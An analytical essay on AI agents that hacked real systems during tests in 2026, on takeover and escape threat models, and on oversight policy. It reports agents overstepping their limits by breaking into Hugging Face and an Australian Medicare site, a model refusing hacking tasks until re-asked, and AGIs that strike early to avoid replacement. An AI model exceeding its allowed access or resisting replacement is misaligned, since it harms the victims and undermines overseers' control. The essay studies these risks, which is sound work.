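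California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that Bonta was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has found, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. No court has ruled yet. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen the agents' exact route, but it didn't need to know the route to stop the test in June.

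### An agent on a Medicare website

A different OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 18 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack began. The agent was researching medical spending and had failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a site that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

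The direct harm seems to have been small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said nobody was believed to have lost personal information. The organisational failure was mostly delay. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, during a review of old training and test runs. It then waited another 29 days to tell the Australian government, by emailing a public address for reporting security problems. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it for nine days.

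OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had learnt that it was better to share partial information early, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Wanting to get the facts right is reasonable, but during that month the website's operator didn't know it had a weakness to fix. OpenAI now promises to notify victims immediately. It is also checking its tests back to November 2025 for other break-ins, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports.

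Other companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during tests, Axios reports. Anthropic's three break-ins happened during misconfigured tests that dated back to April. When several companies have similar accidents, replacing the managers of one of them probably won't be enough. The companies may still have been careless, because a whole industry can share a bad habit.

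### Do forecasters assume too much competence?

Most stories about AI takeover describe a brilliant AI defeating a reasonably competent humanity. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* suggests that writers do this to persuade sceptics, who ask how an AI could win if people behaved sensibly. But people might not behave sensibly, and then an AI only slightly more capable than humans could cause a catastrophe, even though a careful civilisation would have caught the AI.

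The essay gives several real examples of incompetence. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the scores that a model was learning from, so it learnt to write the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and found out only after training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it deleting her messages. She presumably knew more about the risks of AI than almost anyone, so ignorance can't explain every such mistake.

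The essay then gives hypothetical examples of worse failures of the same kind. A government might order a company to switch off its safety filters because they were hurting industry. Developers might decline to use an effective method because it would raise their costs by 2 per cent. An AI with human helpers might even develop a dangerous virus and describe some of the work in public, while the people who objected lacked the power to stop it.

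One reader replied that a civilisation's incompetence might protect it. Advanced AI depends on chip factories, research laboratories and a lot of working software. A badly run world might have a disaster that wrecked these things and stopped AI development while leaving many people alive. That could well happen, but the disaster would have to come before one caused by AI. The essay also doesn't show how common such blunders are, because it lists failures without counting the times staff noticed a problem and fixed it.

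The attack on Hugging Face only partly supports the essay. The agents were skilled enough to find software faults that nobody had known about. But to defend against them, OpenAI only needed somebody to stop a suspicious test on 27 June or switch on a monitor that it already had. Forecasters who assume that a company will always do such simple things are probably too optimistic.

Another reader thought that much of the disagreement over whether people can make AI safe comes from different assumptions about competence. Optimists point to methods that could work, while some pessimists agree that the methods could work but doubt that organisations will use them properly. If so, evidence about how companies behave could change people's minds more than another technical result. The same reader hoped for a near miss damaging enough to make organisations more careful. The essay's author shares that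 hope and thinks that most futures in which humanity survives include something like it.

### Does disclosure show a good safety culture?

High-reliability organisations admit and repair their mistakes, so the incidents of 2026 also count in OpenAI's favour. It published a long account of its failures and gave outside researchers more than a thousand unedited transcripts. It also searched old records for break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in on the Medicare site without OpenAI's email. Information Age reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations and was spending over $500,000 a day on the search in early October.

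But OpenAI didn't disclose everything promptly or voluntarily. Hugging Face announced the July attack and reported it to the police before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to SGGP, California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 cases, but made only 27 of those cases public. In a healthy safety culture, one team would also have passed the May warning to another. So far there is better evidence that OpenAI can learn from accidents than that it can act on warnings beforehand.

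The number of known incidents is a poor way to compare developers, because it depends on how hard each developer looks for them. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents and finds 80, while another has 400 and finds 20. The second would look four times as safe despite having four times as many incidents. A developer that keeps no records or never discloses what it finds could look safer than both. At the hearing where Kwon apologised, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that his company hadn't found any similar cases involving Australian government websites. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly Anthropic searched, since a developer that had never checked could truthfully say the same.

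## Could one careless developer undo the care of all the others?

Even if nearly every developer learns from the accidents of 2026, one that doesn't could still lose control of an AGI. How much harm would follow depends on whether the other developers' AGIs could stop it. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that in many scenarios they couldn't, even if they were both safe and powerful. His argument has roughly these premises:

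1. Somebody will eventually build an out-of-control AGI unless something prevents it.
2. Attack may be easier than defence.
3. People won't fully trust their own safe AGIs, and responsible owners will be reluctant to use them aggressively.
4. The defenders' resources are limited.

Suppose an escaped AGI is trying to cut off a country's electricity and can do it by breaking into any one of a thousand substations. A safe AGI could look for weaknesses in all of them, but it would need permission from every company that owns one, and an engineer might have to approve each repair. The escaped AGI needs to find only one weakness and can exploit it without waiting for permission.

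Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem, and sees only drastic options left. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI, or build a huge defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. They could also deliberately give up human oversight and rely on friendly but non-corrigible AGIs, which people couldn't correct or switch off, for fear of what an AGI outside human oversight might do.

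He thinks none of these is likely to happen, because AGIs that are both safe and powerful enough are hard to build, responsible people would hesitate to use them forcefully, and a small mistake in carrying out the plan could be disastrous. He writes in his introductory series that he hopes the argument is wrong.

### Many small risks

The first premise becomes more plausible as the number of developers grows. Suppose each developer has a 1 per cent chance per year of a disastrous release, independently of the others. With *n* developers, the chance of at least one such release in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

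| Developers | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.3% |

Each of the 50 developers would have to reduce its own yearly risk to about 0.1 per cent to bring their combined yearly risk back down to 4.9 per cent.

Developers aren't equally careful, and the worst of them can account for most of the danger. If 49 developers each have a risk of 0.1 per cent and one has a risk of 10 per cent, the combined risk is 14.3 per cent. If the 49 careful developers all halved their risk, the total would fall only to 12.2 per cent. If the careless one reduced its risk to 1 per cent instead, the total would fall to 5.7 per cent.

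These sums depend on the developers' failures being independent, which is doubtful because developers use similar methods, hire from each other and read the same research. In the extreme case, a shared method either works for everyone or fails for everyone. The chance of a disaster would then stay at 1 per cent however many developers there were, although 50 AGIs might escape at once.

The 1 per cent is also a guess about a technology that nobody has built. It might reflect an even chance that such releases aren't dangerous at all, and a yearly risk of 2 per cent per developer if they are. With 50 developers, the chance of a disaster in the first year would then be 31.8 per cent, and the chance of one ever happening could not exceed 50 per cent.

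Developers also react to each other. Racing can make them more careless, while a frightening accident can lead them to take more care. The table is therefore a poor forecast, but it still shows why the number of developers matters even when the risk from each is small.

### The most optimistic judge decides

Someone who is neither selfish nor lazy can still make a disastrous release. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate how, when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the person with the highest opinion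 of it decides whether it happens.

In their model, a step has a true value for the common good, V, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each of N people wants to take the step only if V is positive, but sees only an estimate, V plus a random error. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of the N people does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

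Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. Nobody in the model is biased, and the average of their estimates would usually be close to the truth, but any one of them can go ahead regardless of the average.

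The problem is much smaller when a step is obviously terrible. At a V of −3, even with 50 people, the chance that at least one would go ahead is only 6.5 per cent. But this depends on the size of the harm compared with the size of people's errors in judging it. Informed people disagree enormously about how dangerous AGI would be, so releasing a dangerous one may not be obviously terrible to everyone able to do it, even though hardly anything could be worse.

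Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their evidence, hold a majority vote, or defer to a law that decides for all of them. Each person can also allow for the curse privately by setting a higher bar for acting. In one version of the model, a person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent and is weaker for those who take their own fallibility into account. This is true, but a developer who reasons that way is already being careful. National laws are also limited, because the country with the most favorable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it.

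A serious objection to all this deference is that mavericks have brought about a lot of progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have kept past mavericks from acting too often. Moreover, if a developer wrongly holds back a safe AGI system, the world gets it later or from someone else, while a wrongful release might be impossible to undo.

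The curse also applies to Byrnes's drastic options. If ten careful developers could each use an AGI to shut down every other project by force, the one that most underestimated the dangers of doing so would probably act first. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues for reaching safety through many acts by different people and institutions, which takes more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. If everyone had to agree, however, the most pessimistic party could block a good plan. A majority vote avoids both problems if the losers accept the result.

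### How many could act?

Few companies can train a frontier model, and doing so is getting more expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023.

Developers can catch up with the leading AI models using much less computing power than the leaders used. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took roughly 11 times as many, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, roughly 86 times as many. Yet on Epoch's index of general capability, Kimi scored 148, Grok 147 and GPT-5 150, which are too close to rank with confidence. Epoch calls its computing estimates for GPT-5 and Grok speculative, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

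Moonshot also published Kimi's weights, the trained parameters that make the model work. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter such an open-weight model without paying to train it. The number of people who could misuse or mishandle a dangerous AGI therefore depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and estimates of that gap vary. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' hacking skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later comparison. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

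| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not. The gap on real work may be larger still. But evaluators often run open models through outside providers to keep their questions secret, and faulty set-ups there could make the models look worse than they are. The sources disagree on the trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months seen during most of 2025, while *How far behind are open models?* finds that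 the overall gap has been growing since January 2025.

On any of these estimates, the lag is under a year. If it stayed that short and developers kept publishing their best models, anyone could download an equally capable AGI within a year of the first dangerous one. It might even run on ordinary equipment, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

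Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. AISI points out that users can remove the model's safeguards and run it where no one is watching. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times until it complied.

But the pattern may not last. None of today's open models is an AGI in Byrnes's sense, and a company that built an AGI might keep it private, for profit or out of caution. If AGI also needed computers that only a handful of companies own, the number of developers who could be careless with it might stay small for years. Seth Herd, however, argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that unless someone uses an early AGI to stop others from being built, the world will probably contain more and more AGIs that can improve themselves, even if each obeys its owner.

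### Is attack easier than defence?

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post written partly with AI, otto.barten and Martin (2025) argue that attackers often have the advantage because a defender has to protect every weak point. If a defender secured each of a thousand substations with 99.9 per cent reliability, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one was unsecured.

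Layers of imperfect safeguards can help here too, but otto.barten and Martin warn that overcoming the defences in a single field, such as biological weapons, might be enough for a takeover even if every other defence held.

A published software fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had used Firefox security fixes, which were published but not yet sent to users, to build working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Defenders can therefore find a fix and still fail to protect users if they distribute it slowly.

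Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes the best-known case for defence. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) replies to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin objects that the AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He thinks people in a world that can cure ageing should also be able to protect themselves much better.

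Buterin's most specific example is about disease. He supposes that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne infection fourfold, instant tests followed by quarantine threefold, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, they would now infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. But his overall estimate is a range of 10- to 20-fold, and at the low end each patient would still infect 1.5 others, so the outbreak would grow. An attacker could also design a disease to evade one of the measures. Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and says his argument doesn't cover insect-sized killer drones.

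Buterin expects defenders to eventually win in computer security. If everyone has AI that is excellent at finding faults, developers can use it to find the faults in their own code before releasing it. He also wants people to have AI assistants that protect them from manipulation, run on their own devices and serve their interests. The assistant could be somewhat less capable than the manipulator and still help, because the manipulator would have to fool both it and the person.

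These defences wouldn't depend on knowing who the attacker is. Buterin calls this approach "armor the sheep", rather than hunting down all the wolves. It is attractive against a careless developer, whom nobody may have thought to watch. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armour is better when feasible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because body armour for everyone wouldn't be practical.

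Open-weight models may help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, called that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue may be right about well-staffed technology companies and Papadatos about hospitals, but an escaped AGI could choose to attack the hospitals.

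### Can careful developers use a head start?

If careful developers have far more computing power than the careless one, they can run more copies of their AGIs and search for weaknesses faster. They may also be months ahead. The advantage of a head start depends on how quickly AGIs improve. If their strength, however measured, doubles every six months, a developer six months behind has AGIs half as strong as the leader's. If it doubles every month, that developer's AGIs are one sixty-fourth as strong.

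Buterin made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors, but if the growth rate rises, even a small lead widens. In the worst case, one developer makes a sudden breakthrough and takes over before anyone else can make the same one.

Kokotajlo fears that if a misaligned AI had a six-month lead, aligned AIs could not overcome it. In Byrnes's scenario, safe AGIs may already be in place when a careless developer builds a dangerous one. Kokotajlo's reasoning would then favour the defenders, unless attack is so much easier than defence that an AGI six months behind can still win.

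Safety takes time, however, so careful developers may not be in front. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects making an AGI safe to delay a company by more than that. Tom Davidson, replying to him, thought a six-month delay seemed fine, because taking over and building the infrastructure to do so would take years. He concluded that if defenders can safely be somewhat behind, it is safer to have several AGI projects, at least one of which may get safety right, than to merge them into one.

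A company with a stronger AGI may not be free to use it. Under the third premise, the company might reasonably forbid its AGI to act without approval because it can't be sure the AGI is safe. The law also limits what the AGI can do. otto.barten and Martin compare defensive AIs to existing institutions. One that worked like a private security firm could protect its clients' computers but do little about an attacker's. One that worked like a police force could act only after a crime and only in its own country. One that worked like an army could strike abroad, but might start a war. Meanwhile, an escaped AGI could hack into servers, steal money and use it to hire people.

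Defenders also have legal advantages that an escaped AGI lacks. They can ask governments for help, raise money openly and warn the public, and people have more reason to believe them. Governments could decide in advance who may disconnect a data centre and on what evidence. otto.barten and Martin worry that looser rules for defensive AI could themselves become dangerous, and a permanent right for an AGI to enter anyone's computer certainly would be. A narrow emergency power that a person has to invoke seems easier to justify, but it is slower.

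Striking a rival before it finishes its AGI is more drastic, and makes sense mainly if defence is hopeless. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that if building defences is easier than attacking, it is at least as reasonable as striking first.

### Would an early failure be a warning?

The first AGI to escape might be too weak to take over the world. A cautious AGI would wait until it was sure of success, but otto.barten and Martin give reasons why an AGI might act sooner. It might expect its developer to replace it within months, and prefer a small chance of success to none. It might want something less than world takeover, or overestimate its abilities. People could then stop it and learn from the attempt.

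This possibility complicates one of Buterin's arguments. He hopes that good but imperfect defences would deter an AI, because an AI that already held a powerful position wouldn't risk it on an attack that might partly fail. An AGI that expected to be replaced would have much less to lose, so deterrence would work worst on the kind of AGI most likely to attack early. This is tolerable if early attackers are too weak to succeed, but dangerous if attack is so easy that even a weak AGI can.

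A warning also has to change what people do, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AGI development, doubts that it would. Replying to Kokotajlo's post, he pointed out that even Covid-19 hadn't led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences. The incidents of 2026 are more encouraging in one respect, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations. But OpenAI had missed earlier signs that its agents were misbehaving, and a developer that pays no attention to its own accidents is unlikely to learn from accidents at other companies.

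### How reliable would defence have to be?

Defenders might have to succeed many times. If 50 developers each had a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous release every year for ten years, there would be about five such releases on average. If defenders had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one got through would still be 39 per cent. If they had a 99 per cent chance, it would be 4.9 per cent. Defenders could improve after each attack, but so could attackers, and a single failure might leave defenders unable to try again.

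Most of the disagreement is therefore about Byrnes's premise on attack and defence. Someone who expects attackers to win easily will think even a few AGI developers are too many, while someone who expects nearly every attack to fail can accept a careless developer as a serious nuisance. The other premises matter mostly because they affect this one, since distrust, legal limits and scarce resources all keep defenders from using their full strength.

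Much of the dispute is about how much time defenders would have. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that a friendly AGI of comparable strength could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, and that longer timelines leave more room for defences. But he doubts that a friendly AGI will be close enough to the frontier when it is needed. Herd, commenting on otto.barten and Martin's post, thinks such defences could work against AGI but not against an AI that invents truly superhuman strategies, so they would provide months or years of safety. AISI treats the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier as time for defenders to prepare. A few months may be enough to patch a browser and send the update to users, but not to install new air filters in every school and hospital.

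## What could keep oversight in place?

Racing developers and a careless developer outside the race need different remedies. A handful of large companies would probably obey a law, and some have asked for one, so rules that apply to all of them could remove the advantage of cutting oversight. A developer that doesn't believe in the danger, or expects to go unnoticed, may ignore the same rules. To stop that developer, governments have to control something it needs, such as chips.

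### Tests that can block a model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of frontier development. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, companies would have to assess a model's risks when they train it, use it internally or sell it. Government agencies or authorised third parties would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Regulators could stop the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards hadn't kept up.

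The power to block makes a large difference to a developer's incentives. In the simplest version of the two-developer game, thin oversight is the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose an auditor examines both developers and bars any that it catches with thin oversight, leaving the prize to the other. If it bars both, nobody wins. Careful oversight becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, once the auditor catches more than about 22.5 per cent of offenders, so catching one in four would be enough. If the same auditor could only fine offenders, the fine would have to exceed 80, or four-fifths of the prize. A critical report with no penalty would change nothing unless customers or investors acted on it.

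The calculation assumes that a developer can't predict whether it will be caught, but the developer may know what the auditor will look for, and models can recognise tests. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. A legal power to block unsafe models achieves little if nobody knows how to identify them.

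thezvi supports Amodei's audits but doubts that they would have teeth. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they chose to. He adds that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that it uses "for real".

A company that chooses its own auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, an earlier Anthropic framework would require each large developer to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would discourage "evaluator shopping". Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

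Someone in government still has to judge whether the audits are any good. Pistillo and colleagues want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set up a task force on reporting. The center gets about $10 million a year. That is roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In October, OpenAI was spending about $10 million every 20 days just to search its own records for break-ins.

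### Evaluators inside the company

An audit at release comes too late to catch a company that is careless while building a model. In his September essay, Amodei therefore proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. The precedent he cites is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

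NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that the evaluators would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. An evaluator at OpenAI in June could have asked why a test was continuing after staff had traced suspicious activity to its agents. A company that expected such questions might stop the test before anyone asked.

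A small team of evaluators couldn't read the work of 30,000 agents, but it could plant faults and see whether the company's monitors and staff caught them, the kind of test that Pistillo and colleagues recommend. The arrangement is weak while it remains voluntary, because the company decides what evaluators may see and could end their access after an embarrassing report. A law could make access a condition of training large models. It would also have to specify who could act on the evaluators' findings, since access alone wouldn't let them stop a dangerous experiment.

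### A waiting period for new models

Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own 14-day wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei calls the wait a control rod, which is Byrnes's example of a safety method worked out in advance.

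A November post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, explains how an auditor could enforce such a delay. The developer first sends the auditor a hash, a short string computed from the model's exact weights. Changing the weights changes the hash, so the auditor can later confirm which model the developer registered without holding the model. Until the wait is over, the developer may use the model only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults, such as those that appear only when many agents work together, take longer to find.

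Developers could keep training the model during the wait. If they had to stop training each time they registered a version, they would register fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early, for example to counter another model that was already doing damage.

A hash can't reveal that a company is using a model it never registered. Embedded evaluators could help by hashing the models running on the company's servers and comparing the hashes with the auditor's list, provided they knew about all the servers.

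Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow AI progress less than he hopes. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested his proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, about a third of a year, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

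These figures depend on a forecast of how AI will automate research, and the forecast may be wrong. Even a short wait could prevent an accident if testers find a fault and someone has the power to extend the wait until the company has fixed it. But a wait that always ends on day 60, whatever the tests show, only postpones the accident.

### A ceiling on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think people could lose control of even an AI perfectly aligned with human values if it became far too intelligent for them to understand. The limit would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Diario TI's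 *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still supervise what models do.

OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If the model assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the words that actually appear, its perplexity is the product of these probabilities raised to the power −1/*n*. For example, if a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. More capable models tend to have lower perplexity.

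Perplexity is a poor basis for a shared limit if companies can't check each other's figures. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company near the limit could therefore become much more capable by improving those techniques, without crossing it. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Amodei still welcomed the measure as a step towards a common one, and the essay combines it with other tests.

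The two proposals differ most over who decides. Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman describe an agreement between AI companies but don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* had argued that governments should decide the pace of AI through democratic processes, and that no single lab, company or special interest should. An agreement between companies could still be useful until there is a law, but the companies might not be allowed to make such an agreement.

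### May rivals agree to slow down?

US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as rivals fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. An agreement by two AI companies to delay their next models looks much like an agreement to limit output.

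Safety may be a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that anyone who thought it too dangerous should ask Congress to change the law. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

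Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that, besides discouraging pauses, the fear of an antitrust investigation may deter companies from testing models together, sharing information about risks or pooling resources, even when this is clearly beneficial. A company may be deterred even if it doesn't expect to lose in court. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so a cautious lawyer may advise against a meeting that has only a small chance of leading to a lawsuit.

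The problem is more serious for some forms of agreement than for others. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways developers could stop work on a model with dangerous capabilities. The legal risks in the table are rough assessments, not the paper's own ratings.

| How the pause comes about | Likely risk under competition law |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, as long as the developers don't coordinate |
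| Developers agree to pause under certain conditions | High, because rivals are jointly restricting what they produce |
| Developers agree to pause if any of their models fails a single auditor's tests | Still substantial, though the auditor reduces the need for rivals to exchange secrets |
| A law requires developers to run the tests and pause if a model is dangerous | Low, because each developer is obeying the law |

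If developers are willing to be careful whenever they trust their rivals to be, an agreement between them to slow down or pause would help most, but competition law is also strictest on that kind of agreement. An article on the legal site Lawfare quotes a market-leading AI company that expects to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably do the same. Without some contact, each company would have to guess whether the others had accepted such an offer. Even making the offer publicly carries some risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Department of Justice, has previously treated a company's remarks to investors as an invitation to collude.

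The two agencies could reduce the uncertainty without waiting for Congress. Another Lawfare article recommends that they confirm in guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Congress could add a safe harbour, which would let companies cooperate in defined ways without fear of prosecution. Amodei also wants limited exemptions for safety work, with governments helping to arrange the discussions.

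An antitrust exemption that is too broad could protect an ordinary cartel. Three leading companies might announce a six-month safety pause, keep selling their existing models, and raise prices because nobody was about to release a better one. A safe harbour could guard against this by covering only written agreements with a fixed end date and requiring a government observer at every meeting. Companies could discuss tests and release dates there, but not prices or customers. Guidance from the antitrust agencies alone would be less secure, since a new administration could withdraw it and it wouldn't prevent private lawsuits.

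### Liability and insurance

Liability works without an agreed pause or a detailed test. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, and it usually knows more about its system than a regulator does. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. Otherwise, a company could follow the rules and ignore a danger they don't cover.

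But courts act only after harm has happened, and a developer can't pay out more than it owns. Compulsory insurance could make developers pay some of the cost in advance. Suppose a developer must insure itself against $10 billion of harm, and an insurer estimates the yearly chance of a full claim at 1 in 200 with thin oversight and 1 in 1,000 with careful oversight. Before the insurer adds its own costs, the yearly premiums would be $50 million and $10 million. Careful oversight would save the developer $40 million a year, enough to pay for a $16 million safety measure that a small chance of a fine had not justified.

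Insurance can help keep oversight in place only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones. If they can't, they will charge both about the same, and careful developers will gain nothing from their care. Insurers would have good reason to send inspectors because their own money is at stake, but those inspectors would face the same unsolved testing problems as government auditors. Insurers also need claims from different customers to be fairly independent. If several developers use the same flawed method, their claims could all arrive at once.

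Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, a $10 billion policy covers 1 per cent of it, and the premium reflects only that share of the danger. The United States has had a similar problem with nuclear power since the 1950s. Reactor operators have to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but the law caps their liability beyond that. This compensates victims of accidents up to a certain size but gives operators no financial reason to worry about larger ones. Strict safety regulation has to address those, and thezvi similarly concludes that liability is vital for AI but not enough on its own.

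### What binds developers in December 2026?

None of the main measures now in place would impose a waiting period or a ceiling on capability.

| Measure | Who it covers | What it involves | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No, because it is voluntary |
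| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that put such models on the EU market, with stricter duties for the most powerful | Testing, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents | The European Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the EU market |
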